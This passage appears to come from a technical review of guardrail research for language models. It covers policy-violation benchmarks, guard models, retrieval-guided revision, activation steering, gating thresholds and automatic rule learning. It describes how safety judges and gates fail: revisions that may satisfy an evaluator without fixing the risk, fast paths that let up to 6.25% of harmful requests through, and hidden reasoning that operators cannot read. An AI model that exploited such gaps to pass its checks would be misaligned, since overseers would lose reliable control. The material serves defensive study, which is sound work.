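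*SafePyramid* covers ten general models and five guard models, which are trained to act as guardrails. Only two of the guard models could read a whole policy and return a list. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model listed exactly the right rules:

| Model | Single rules | Dependencies | New frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
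| Kimi K2.6 | 50.4 | 29.6 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.8 | 30.1 | 10.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 45.4 | 30.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0 | 30.2 | 13.1 |
| Hunyuan HY3 Preview | 39.2 | 31.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 51.9 | 24.8 | 10.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.7 | 20.3 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

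As in Eliav's test, an all-or-nothing score is harder to achieve with more rules. If GPT-5.5 judged every rule independently with the same accuracy, it would need to be right about 96% of the time to match either 54.0% of 16-rule lists or 35.3% of 29-rule lists. The fall between the first two levels could therefore come from having more rules to judge, even if the exceptions add no difficulty. For GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, the same calculation gives 94% at the first level and 87% at the second, so dependencies do seem to make the task harder for that model. At the third level, GPT-5.5's implied accuracy also falls, to about 94%.

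Mistakes in the answer key would lower the scores further. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three of them voted on each label. Experts reviewed a random sample and agreed with the labels more than 90% of the time. If 1% of the labels were wrong, a perfect model would match about 72% of the lists at the third level. There is no human score for comparison.

At the first level, distractors caused few of the mistakes, while decisive rules often accounted for more than 90%. Models reacted to keywords without checking who had said something or whether the speaker was rejecting it. For someone building a store, these errors suggest that retrieving a few related but irrelevant rules is not the main problem for strong models, at least when they only have to judge a conversation.

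At the second level, most models made more mistakes with exceptions than with any other type. A common mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply. For example, a model might permit a message to a real competitor just because the word "training" appears. At the third level, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a conditional rule as broken when it should have used that rule to judge another one.

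### Judging one rule at a time

A system can also ask about each rule separately and combine the answers. In this version of the test, *SafePyramid* gives the model one rule with the relevant parts of the policy already gathered. The three guard models that couldn't return a list could take part here too. The table shows exact matches for the whole policy, then for one rule at a time:

| Model | Single rules | Dependencies | New frameworks |
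| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 51.5 | 12.9 → 12.1 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6 → 46.5 | 2.0 → 42.3 | 0.2 → 8.0 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 36.8 → 37.5 | 2.3 → 28.4 | 0.0 → 5.2 |
| FlexGuard-Qwen3-8B | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM-14B-Qwen | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The paper calls GPT-5.5's gain small, based on an average over the three levels and a more lenient score. That average hides a 16-point gain on dependencies and a six-point loss on single rules. Seeing the full list may help a model decide which of several similar rules a chatbot broke. GPT-5.5 also refused to assess 7.9% of cases when it read whole policies and 2.1% when it read single rules. The scores exclude refusals, so the two columns cover slightly different cases.

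Judging rules separately helps most when they depend on one another, but someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rules. A safety store can record those links in advance, as SafeHarbor does with its pairs. The jump from 2.0% to 42.3% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B suggests that a small guard model does much better when it doesn't have to find the links itself. Judging rules separately takes one call per rule, or about 33 calls for an average policy at the third level. Retrieving only a few rules would reduce that number.

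More reasoning also helps. Raising GPT-5.5 from low to its highest reasoning effort improved the more lenient score by 5.5 points on dependencies and 14.5 on new frameworks, but made little difference on single rules. Running Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets it work through a task in steps, raised its exact matches on dependencies from 33.3% to 41.1% in a smaller sample, but the gain on new frameworks was only one point.

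### Training guard models on changed policies

A guard model could also practise applying exceptions before it has to use an unfamiliar policy. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding et al., 2026) trains guard models to check records of an agent's actions against a policy supplied at the time of the check. Its 10,939 training examples have policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some examples change a permission, condition, threshold or exception while keeping the agent's actions the same, and others change the actions under the same policy. *AdaGuard* also reorders and renumbers rules, which shouldn't affect the verdict, and adds related rules that the agent didn't break.

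These variations teach distinctions that a broad category would miss. For example, if an agent tries to send a file and the tool returns an error, the record shows a violation of a rule against attempting to send files but not of a rule against sending them.

The model writes an explanation and then lists the broken rules. A further round of training gives partial credit for partly correct lists. The exact list earns 1 point, finding one of two broken rules earns about 0.33, and a list with no correct rules earns −0.5. A reward based only on detecting that something was wrong would give the exact and partly correct lists the same score.

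On Feng and colleagues' own test, AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version judged whether an agent had broken any rule with 89.3% accuracy. DynaGuard, an earlier guard model for custom policies, scored 67.3% at the same size. On DynaBench, the test that came with DynaGuard, AdaGuard scored 71.8%, the DynaGuard model of the same size 74.2%, and the larger DynaGuard-8B 80.1%. Each model did better on its own developers' test, so training on altered policies may teach the style of those policies as well as the general skill.

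These percentages also measure only yes-or-no verdicts. DynaGuard-8B, which scored 80.1% on DynaBench, found exactly the right rules in only 6.5% of the easiest *SafePyramid* cases. Many DynaBench rules are simple instructions, such as a ban on emojis. An operator choosing a guard model should therefore test it on policies with exceptions like those in the operator's own policy.

### Keeping a higher rule when the task conflicts with it

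A model that can identify the rule with priority may still fail to follow it while working on a task. Potham's grid-world experiment tests this. The prompt describes one rule as the highest priority, overriding all other tasks, and asks the agent to reach a green square. Each rule has four layouts. The agent can reach the goal without breaking the rule in two of them, but not in the other two, where the right choice is to give up. Six models played each layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for 1,440 runs in total.

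The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model kept the rule:

| Model | Stay off red tiles | Leave the blue key | Get the ball before opening a door |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4 mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75 | 30 | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 100 | 100 |

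The two models that reason before acting were the most reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash stepped on a red tile in every run, despite being told that the ban on red tiles overrode everything else.

Potham suggests that the third rule worked so well because it tells the agent what to do, while the others tell it what to avoid. The tasks also differed, so the experiment can't show whether this is the reason. An agent that never manages to open a door also follows the third rule.

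Following a rule and planning around it are different skills. In layouts where the agent could obey the rule and still reach the goal, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking reached it more than 80% of the time without a rule and 20% of the time with one. o4 mini never broke a rule, but it reached the goal in only 40% of the runs with one. Many agents moved back and forth without making progress. A program that checks each move could keep any of these agents off the red tiles, but it wouldn't help them find another route to the goal.

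## Applying retrieved guidance before, during and after generation

Potham's agents had the rule in their prompt from the start, whereas a program checking their moves would apply it only after they had chosen one. A system can put rules and examples in the prompt before the model writes, use them to change the model's internal calculations while it writes, or check the finished draft against them and have the model revise it. MENTOR can do all three, and Shan and colleagues measured most of the steps separately.

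### How MENTOR handles a request

MENTOR uses separate models to search for rules, write the answer and judge it:

1. Qwen3-32B searches the expert rule tree and the rules learned from earlier corrections, and selects those that fit the request.
2. The answering model receives the rules with the request and writes a draft.
3. DeepSeek-V3, the evaluator, scores the draft's safety from 1 to 5. If the score is 5, the user gets the draft.
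4. If the score is lower, the evaluator writes a report on what is wrong, and the answering model revises the draft.
5. The evaluator scores the revision. If it fails, the answering model tries once more.

If the last revision also fails, the study keeps it and counts it as unsafe. An operator could replace it with a fixed refusal.

The evaluator looks for risks that the request doesn't state. It is instructed to consider how everyone affected would see the answer, what would happen if the user followed it, and which laws or professional duties apply. In one of Shan and colleagues' examples, a student says that a scar like Harry Potter's would be cool and asks whether any medicine in the school lab would make the process less painful. Without guidance, Llama-3.1-8B began to list medications. The student never mentions self-harm, so a keyword filter would probably miss the risk.

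The table gives the jailbreak success rate (JSR), the percentage of answers scored below 5, on 1,500 test requests about education, finance and management:

| Model | No guidance | Rules in prompt | Up to one revision | Up to two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 14 models | 57.8 | 11.6 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.5 | 36.3 | 24.5 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 13.5 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
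| GPT-5 | 30.8 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

On average, the rules in the prompt account for 46 of the 53 percentage points gained. With the rules alone, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, still had much more for the revisions to fix than the larger models did.

The revisions don't use the knowledge base directly. In the published algorithm, the evaluator receives only the request and the answer, and the answering model revises from the evaluator's report. The effects of revision and stored rules can therefore be compared. For GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, the average JSR was 63.2% with neither, 26.8% with revision alone, 8.9% with rules alone, and 2.6% with both. A strong evaluator can thus lower JSR substantially without a knowledge base, but the rules lowered it more and needed only one draft.

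### What the prompt can do to the answer

Retrieved text can also distract the model from the request. Shan and colleagues tested RePD, an earlier defence that retrieves known jailbreak templates and has the model break the request into parts before answering. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B often responded to the retrieved jailbreak instead of the user, giving refusals that were safe but irrelevant. GPT-4o's average helpfulness fell from 4.75 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 5. They had to rebuild RePD's store from public data, so the original may work better. Still, a prompt should clearly separate the user's request from reference material.

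MENTOR had a much smaller effect on helpfulness. With up to one revision, the average for the three models fell from 4.81 to 4.61. The largest drop was for GPT-4o on education, from 4.84 to 4.21. These requests all carry some risk, so a less helpful answer may sometimes be the right one. The loss of about 1% on benign tasks, mentioned earlier, covers only answers written in a single pass, so it doesn't include any harm from revising ordinary answers that the evaluator wrongly rejects.

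### Steering the model while it writes

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer passes on a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activation steering changes these numbers directly. For each rule, Shan and colleagues generate texts that follow the rule and texts that break it, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

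*v* = (1/*N*₊) Σᵢ *a*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − (1/*N*₋) Σⱼ *a*(*x*ⱼ⁻).

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation for text *x*, the *N*₊ texts marked + follow the rule, and the *N*₋ texts marked − break it. Whatever the two sets share, such as topic or language, should mostly cancel out, leaving the direction that separates following the rule from breaking it.

When a request arrives, the system retrieves rules as usual and adds their vectors to the activation at the same layer:

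*a*′(*q*) = *a*(*q*) + α*v*ₛ + α*v*ₗ.

The vector *v*ₛ comes from the expert rules and *v*ₗ from the learned ones, and α sets the steering strength. For example, if activations had only two numbers, the rule-following texts might average (4, 1) and the rule-breaking texts (1, 1), so the steering vector would be their difference, (3, 0). If the request's activation is (2, 2) and α is 1, steering with this rule alone changes it to (5, 2). Later layers use the new activation, and the model's weights stay the same.

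Shan and colleagues tested steering on two small open models. The table gives JSR in percent:

| Model and domain | No guidance | Rules in prompt | Steering | Rules in prompt, up to one revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, education | 65.8 | 34.4 | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, finance | 60.0 | 20.0 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, management | 72.4 | 26.0 | 22.8 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, education | 80.4 | 40.2 | 34.4 | 27.6 |
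| Qwen2.5-7B, finance | 91.4 | 30.8 | 29.8 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, management | 93.8 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 24.8 |
| Average | 77.3 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 20.8 |

Steering beat prompting by 4.3 points on average, but nearly all the advantage was in education, where it averaged 11.2 points. In finance and management it averaged 0.9 points, or four or five answers out of 500. Shan and colleagues chose the layer for each model by searching on education requests. They kept those requests separate from the test, so the education result is legitimate, but the best layer may differ between domains. The paper's description suggests that steered models still receive the rules as text. If so, the 4.3 points are the gain from adding steering to a prompt, and steering alone might do worse.

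Steering adds very little computation while the model is running. For Llama-3.1-8B, it takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with the model's own billions of operations. Preparation takes more work because every new rule needs two sets of sample texts and every model needs its own vectors and layer search. Like DynaRule, steering needs access to the model's internals.

Steering may also handle exemptions badly. A model with a prohibition and an exemption in its prompt can check whether the exemption applies. Steering adds the vectors for both rules whether or not the exemption applies, and if one pushes towards declining and the other towards answering, they partly cancel out.

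### One model as both gate and judge

DeepSeek-V3's scores determine both which drafts need revision and the JSR. The answering model revises only drafts that score below 5, so revision can lower the JSR but can't raise it. The JSR would fall even if the revisions only added phrases that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Shan and colleagues hide the passing score from the answering model, but the model still revises in response to DeepSeek-V3's criticisms.

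Under the strict threshold, an answer that scores 4 because it lacks a warning counts the same as one that scores 1, so an unaided JSR of 57.8% doesn't mean that more than half the answers were dangerous.

To check the results, Shan and colleagues gave the same saved answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Neither model had taken part in writing the rules or revising the answers, and neither saw the original scores. Each used a neutral safety rubric and one based on MENTOR's own questions about consequences and the people affected. The table gives average JSR for GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1:

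| Judge and rubric | No guidance | Rules in prompt | Up to two revisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3, the original judge | 63.2 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, neutral | 72.3 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, MENTOR's questions | 70.0 | 11.3 | 6.4 |
| GLM-5.2, neutral | 69.6 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.2, MENTOR's questions | 53.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 |

The outside judges confirmed the large effect of the rules but found less improvement from the revisions. By DeepSeek-V3's scores, revision removed 71% of the unsafe answers that remained after the rules, compared with 43% to 50% by the other judges' scores. This gap is consistent with some revisions satisfying the evaluator without fixing the problem. The final rate of unsafe answers is probably about 1.5 to 2.5 times as high as the original score indicates, though still low.

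Three annotators also compared the unaided answers with MENTOR's final answers to 900 requests in Chinese and English, without seeing the rules or scores. By majority vote, they judged MENTOR's answer safer in 774 comparisons (86%), equally safe in 108 and less safe in 18. DeepSeek-V3 had scored only about 63% of the unaided answers as unsafe. The annotators may have noticed risks that DeepSeek-V3 missed, or they may have preferred answers with more warnings. Their votes also don't distinguish the effect of the rules from that of the revisions.

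An evaluator used as a gate can also be too strict. In a separate test on 6,202 answers with human safety labels, the evaluator missed nine that people had marked risky and flagged 1,275 that they had marked safe. Reviewers looked at 255 of those flags and agreed with the evaluator on 93.3%, so many of the original labels seem to have been wrong. For example, one response marked safe helped two friends set up a lab to manufacture drugs without asking whether the business was legal. The test answers came from a general dataset, so the results don't show how often the gate would reject good answers in a bank or a school.

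### Retrieving advice after the draft

MENTOR retrieves rules before the model writes. SOSECURE, presented by Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) in *Inference-Time Safety for Code LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, retrieves advice on a program after it has been written. The advice comes from a store of answers and comments from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The store includes those that mention security, provided that the answer or at least one comment has an upvote.

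Searching after the model writes a draft gives the system exact names to match, as RESCUE's preliminary draft does. For example, one generated program runs operating system commands with the setting `shell=True`, which can let an attacker add commands. BM25 finds a discussion that warns against this setting. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn chose BM25 because, in early tests, embedding searches often missed discussions when the danger depended on a particular function or setting.

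The model receives its draft with the five best-matching discussions, and the prompt explicitly allows it to keep its code unchanged. The discussions are only advice, which makes sense because anybody can write them and old answers may stay online for years. MENTOR is stricter and requires revision of any draft that fails its gate.

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn tested SOSECURE with GPT-4 on programs that a scanner had flagged as vulnerable. SALLM and LLMSecEval are sets of security-related programming tasks, and LMSys contains code from real conversations with chatbots. The table gives the percentage of flagged vulnerabilities that the scanner no longer detected afterwards:

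| Test set | Ordinary prompt | Name of the weakness supplied | Retrieved discussions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALLM | 49.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 |
| LLMSecEval | 56.5 | 69.6 | 91.3 |
| LLMSecEval, C code | 53.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| LMSys | 37.5 | 45.8 | 96.7 |

On LMSys, asking GPT-4 to revise its code for security without any retrieved text fixed only 41.2%, so most of the improvement on that set came from the discussions. They also helped much more than the name of the weakness did, perhaps because they explain the danger and suggest an alternative. One program loaded data from users with Python's `pickle` module, which can run code hidden in the data. The retrieved discussion warned about running code dynamically in web applications, but not about `pickle`. With that discussion, GPT-4 switched to JSON, a format that only holds data, which it didn't do when it revised the program without the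 discussion.

The results for C are based on very few programs. The published percentages are consistent with 15 flagged programs out of 40, with SOSECURE fixing 11 of the 15 and the ordinary prompt fixing eight. They also imply that SOSECURE changed only the 11 programs it fixed and left the other 29 unchanged, so GPT-4 seems to have used the option to keep a draft as it was.

The scanner found no new vulnerabilities in any of the revised programs, but a revision can also pass a scan by removing the feature that caused the problem. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn had no functional tests for most programs and checked only ten revisions from each dataset by hand. They found nothing broken, but in RESCUE's results, raw security data harmed programs' basic function, which is a reason to test this properly. For some programs that set up encrypted connections, the retrieved discussions were out of date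 and recommended protocol versions that are now obsolete. GPT-4 only partly corrected the settings, so letting a model ignore advice helps only if it recognises that the advice is bad.

### Gates that spare the easy requests

SOSECURE has no gate, so each program needs a search and a second pass by the model. MENTOR revises only the drafts that fail. At its average failure rates, 100 risky requests need about 118 drafts and 118 scores from the evaluator. Most users wait for one draft and one score, but someone with a difficult request may wait for three of each. MENTOR also can't show an answer word by word, because the evaluator has to score the whole draft first.

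SafeHarbor puts its gate before the agent acts. This placement matters for agents because a revision can't undo a file deletion or a payment. Liu and colleagues compute two scores for every request. The harm score comes from a small neural network that places the request at a point in space and measures its distance from two learned centres, one for harmful requests (*d*ₕ) and one for benign ones (*d*ᵦ):

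*s* = exp(−*d*ₕ) / (exp(−*d*ₕ) + exp(−*d*ᵦ)).

This is the same as 1 / (1 + exp(*d*ₕ − *d*ᵦ)), so only the difference between the distances matters. A request equally far from both centres scores 0.5. A request scores below 0.2 only if it is at least 1.39 units closer to the benign centre than to the harmful one.

The benign score measures how closely the request resembles the nearest harmless example in a database. It equals 1 − ‖*z* − *b*‖²/2, where *z* is the request's embedding and *b* is the example's. For vectors of length 1, this is their cosine similarity.

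A request takes the fast path, with no further checks, if its harm score is below 0.2 and its benign score is above 0.65. Otherwise, the system retrieves the relevant prohibitions and exemptions, and a language model judges the request. Liu and colleagues give the example of an administrator who wants to check a server's configuration and back up some documents. The harm score is 0.09, which is under the limit, but the benign score is 0.54, which is too low, so the request goes to the model. The model finds an exemption for making backup copies and approves the request.

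A gate that lets more requests skip the full check saves time but misses more attacks. With the most permissive benign threshold tested, up to 6.25% of harmful requests took the fast path. With strict settings, fewer than 0.5% did, but only 23% to 25% of benign requests avoided the full check. According to the main text, the system is fast because the fast path handles most safety checks, which doesn't fit these figures.

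The gate also helps with the requests it doesn't approve, because the judge receives both scores. When Liu and colleagues removed the network that computes the harm score, refusals of harmful requests by Qwen2.5-7B fell from 89.2% to 85.2%, while refusals of benign ones stayed at 9.1%.

The judge's instructions describe the user as an authorised administrator and tell the judge to favour helpfulness in ambiguous cases. These instructions may suit an internal developer platform, but a public service would need different ones, and its error rates could be quite different.

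### What the latency figures include

Liu and colleagues report these average times, which they describe as end-to-end, for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | How it works | Time (ms) | Graphics memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GuardAgent | Writes and runs code to check the request | 6,433 | 14 |
| Rule Traverse | Lists 14 risk categories in the prompt | 3,024 | 14 |
| AgentAlign | Fine-tunes the model | 1,728 | 15 |
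| LlamaGuard | Runs a separate classifier first | 379 | 30 |
| SafeHarbor | Uses the gate, stored rules and judge | 307 | 14 |

AgentAlign surprisingly takes over five times as long as SafeHarbor. AgentAlign is a fine-tuned model with no separate safety check, so its 1,728 milliseconds must include writing at least part of a response. SafeHarbor's time probably doesn't include the response, because adding a gate, a search and a judge shouldn't make a model of the same size much faster. Early refusals could save some time, but AgentAlign refuses requests too.

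The most likely explanation is that the times for SafeHarbor and LlamaGuard cover only the safety check. If so, SafeHarbor's 307 milliseconds are in addition to the time the agent takes to respond. The table has no row for the unprotected model, so it doesn't show how much longer a user would wait.

Even for the check alone, 307 milliseconds seems low. SafeHarbor's judge writes a benign interpretation, a possible malicious one and a verdict, totaling about 50 words in each of the two published examples. LlamaGuard, which is only slightly larger than the judge, took 379 milliseconds to produce a short label. SafeHarbor's average could be lower if most of the timed requests took the fast path, but at the strict settings about three-quarters of benign requests don't. The timing test may have used looser settings or an unusually easy mix of requests. Operators should measure the time from request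 to response on their own traffic, with and without the system.

SafeHarbor uses the agent's own model as the judge, so it doesn't need to load a second large model, whereas LlamaGuard doubles the memory needed.

### The cost of reasoning about rules

A judge that writes out its reasoning can take much longer than one that only gives a verdict. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, measured the difference for guardrails that read a policy with each request. They ran one request at a time on an A100 graphics processor. The table gives averages over two benchmarks. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the guardrail finds most violations and raises few false alarms:

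| Guardrail | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, verdict only | 69.3 | 49.4 | 238 |
| Qwen3-4B, with written reasoning | 71.1 | 64.6 | 8,383 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 70.2 | 66.3 | 232 |
| LPG-4B | 84.5 | 77.9 | 748 |

Written reasoning made Qwen3-4B about 35 times slower. Accuracy rose by only two points, but F1 rose by 15, mainly because the model found many more of the violations in one benchmark. An extra eight seconds before every answer would usually be too long for a chat assistant.

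LPG keeps some of the benefit of reasoning without writing the reasoning out. It passes the model's internal state through a small network and feeds the result back as the next input, where a model would normally choose a token and add it to the text. It does this four times to work out what the user wants and six times to compare that with the policy. Then it writes a short verdict with the number of any broken rule. During training, the model learns to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words.

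LPG's average accuracy overstates its performance, because it comes largely from a score of 96.9% on GuardSet-X, and LPG's training data included other examples from that dataset. DynaBench is a better test of the hidden steps. Li and colleagues shuffled some of its policies and removed the rules that had been violated from others. A model trained on the same data scored 68.1% without any reasoning steps, 72.2% with the ten hidden steps, and about 73.1% with written reasoning, which had nearly five times the latency. The hidden steps therefore kept about four of the five points that written reasoning added, but they leave an operator able to see which rule the model cited and unable to read why.

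Unlike the systems built around a store, LPG reads the whole policy, which averages about 14 rules in DynaBench. Retrieval could shorten that list, but it would not guarantee that the model bases its verdict on the rules. Li and colleagues tested this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy so that the correct verdict became "safe", and asking the model to judge again. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases without reasoning and 82% with it. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, although it was trained on custom policies. An operator who deletes a rule from a store should therefore check that the model's decisions change too.

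## Updating the knowledge base from failures

An operator who finds a bad answer can add a rule against it the same day instead of retraining the model. Three recent systems write rules automatically. MENTOR learns from answers it has corrected, LiSA from mistakes that users report, and AutoSpec from records of agents' actions that people have labelled safe or unsafe. All three did well in tests, but a bad rule affects every later request that retrieves it, so new rules need some check before they enter the knowledge base.

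### Rules from corrected answers

MENTOR writes a rule whenever a revision turns a failing answer into a passing one. Qwen3-32B reads the request, the failed answer, the evaluator's criticism and the successful revision. It produces a risk tag that names the danger and a mitigation rule that describes how to handle it. For the student who asked about a painless scar, the tag might be "hidden self-harm" and the rule might be to respond to the student's distress without naming any medicines.

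Each pair of a danger tag and a remedy rule becomes a node in a graph. The system clusters the nodes by both tag and rule, so a search can start from either. Requests in progress use a fixed snapshot of the store, and new nodes take effect in a later snapshot.

Shan and colleagues built a graph of 100 nodes for each domain, using 1,500 requests that they kept apart from the test. The table gives JSR in percent with the whole system and with one part removed:

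| Model | Full MENTOR | Without the learned graph | Without revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 7.0 |

Removing the graph hurt all three models more than removing the revisions did, which is impressive for rules that no expert wrote. The rules also had to work on new cases, because each scenario and each detailed risk factor appeared on only one side of the split. However, all the requests came from the same generation process, and the learned rules may partly reflect what DeepSeek-V3, which was both evaluator and judge, tends to score highly. The outside judges never scored the version without the graph, so their scores can't show whether the graph's benefit depends on DeepSeek-V3's judging.

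The graph was also frozen during the test. MENTOR could revise a test answer but couldn't learn from the revision, so the experiment measures the effect of one batch of learned rules, not continuous updating. The results don't show whether new rules would keep helping as much as the graph grew, or would start to conflict with existing ones.

MENTOR adds new rules to the graph without validating them separately. The evaluator approves one revised answer, and the rule drawn from it then applies to many other requests. Suppose MENTOR corrects an answer about matching a rival's prices and summarises the lesson as "decline to help coordinate prices". The rule would also block a manager's request to set the same prices across the company's own branches. MENTOR would probably never detect that the rule is too broad, because a needless refusal can pass the safety check, and only answers that fail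 the check lead to new rules.

### Policies from users' reports

User reports can correct a guardrail both when it wrongly allows a case and when it wrongly refuses one. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to a guardrail without changing its weights. At the end of each day, Gemini-3.1-pro reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three general policies, each with a recommended decision. One such policy allows people in confidential roles to share public information, such as event schedules.

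LiSA is conservative because it withholds a general policy until there is enough evidence for it. It counts the supports *s* and contradictions *c* for each policy. Simple accuracy, *s*/(*s* + *c*), would already be 100% after one support. LiSA instead starts by treating every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives this distribution once the counts are in:

reliability ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

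The policy's confidence is the 5th percentile of the distribution, so there is a 95% probability that its reliability is higher, given the model's assumptions. The guardrail sees the policy only if its confidence is at least 0.55. Without contradictions, the confidence is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1):

| Supports, no contradictions | Confidence | Does the guardrail see the policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
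| 1 | 0.224 | No |
| 2 | 0.368 | No |
| 3 | 0.473 | No |
| 4 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0.607 | Yes |

A single contradiction raises the requirement from five supports to seven.

To avoid over-general rules, LiSA also looks for groups of similar cases with different correct decisions. In one group, people tell others that a friend attended a public lecture, which was appropriate when the lecture was about interfaith dialogue but inappropriate when it involved a fringe group with radical beliefs. LiSA writes a local rule for each decision and gives both to the guardrail, which must choose the one that fits. Local rules skip the confidence test because they are meant as warnings that a general policy may fail in such cases.

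These local rules vary in quality. In the lecture example, one listed difference is that "Emily expressed concern" while "Sarah shared her growing fears", which is useless for judging a new case.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on two privacy benchmarks and one benchmark of harmful agent tasks. The table gives the final F1, averaged over allowed and refused cases and then over the benchmarks, when some of the reports had the wrong label:

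| Method | No wrong reports | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guardrail without memory | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| AGrail (updated checklist) | 85.7 | 84.6 | 83.2 |
| Synapse (similar past cases) | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| ReasoningBank (general policies only) | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

General policies beat stored cases when all the reports were correct but not when 20% were wrong, because one bad report can turn into guidance for many decisions. LiSA's two safeguards, local rules and a confidence test, helped in different conditions. When all the reports were correct, removing the local rules lowered F1 by 3.1 points, while removing the confidence test lowered it by only 0.3. When 20% were wrong, removing the confidence test lowered F1 from 91.7 to 85.4, and replacing it with simple accuracy lowered F1 to 88.3.

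However, the evidence counts overstate how much evidence a policy has. LiSA treats all the mistakes from one day as a single batch, and a new policy's supports include every report in the batch with the same correct decision, whatever its subject. If users report eight wrongly refused requests and only two concern event schedules, a new policy on event schedules still starts with eight supports and passes at once. When LiSA merges similar policies, it adds their counts together. The policy on public information ended up with 170 supports. LiSA probably counted some reports several times, because the longest simulation had only 500 requests and users reported only mistakes.

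The simulated users also reported every mistake, which real users are unlikely to do, and the wrong labels were random. Real users have more reason to complain about a refusal than about harmful help they wanted. Their reports could therefore gradually make a guardrail too permissive, and random errors don't test for that bias.

### Learning logical rules from agents' actions

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) edits safety rules that experts have already written. Each rule combines predicates, which are yes-or-no tests that a program can run on an agent's action, such as whether a script makes a network call. Each domain has a library of 16 to 24 predicates. A program can enforce the resulting rules without calling a language model.

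The following example extends one from the paper. The current rule blocks any script that makes a recognised network call, and it gets these four scripts wrong:

| Script | Network call | Package manager | Reads credentials | External host | Current result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetches package details | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wrongly blocked |
| Logs in to an internal server | Yes | No | Yes | No | Wrongly blocked |
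| Fetches public weather data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wrongly blocked |
| Sends passwords out through another program | No | No | Yes | Yes | Wrongly allowed |

The learning step uses inductive logic programming, which searches for the simplest combination of predicates that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Here the positive example is the unsafe script that the rule missed, and the negative examples are the safe scripts it blocked. "Reads credentials" and "external host" are each true of a safe script as well, so the method needs both predicates to single out the password script.

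AutoSpec turns the result into possible edits. It could add the combination as another reason to block a script, and add an exception for package managers. The new rule would be

(network call AND NOT package manager) OR (reads credentials AND external host).

This catches the password script and allows the package script, but it still blocks the internal login and the weather request. AutoSpec tests each possible edit on all labelled records and keeps the best one only if it improves the overall score. It repeats this until no edit helps or it reaches a limit. Unlike MENTOR, it checks each change against both safe and unsafe cases before accepting it.

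Ma and colleagues labelled 191 records of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. After learning from 70% of the tasks, AutoSpec scored an F1 of 95.7 for code and 84.2 for robots on the other 30%. The code rules caught 91.7% of the unsafe tasks with no false alarms. The robot rules caught 88.9%, but one in five of the tasks they blocked was safe. These percentages are rough because the tests included only about 57 code tasks and 30 robot tasks.

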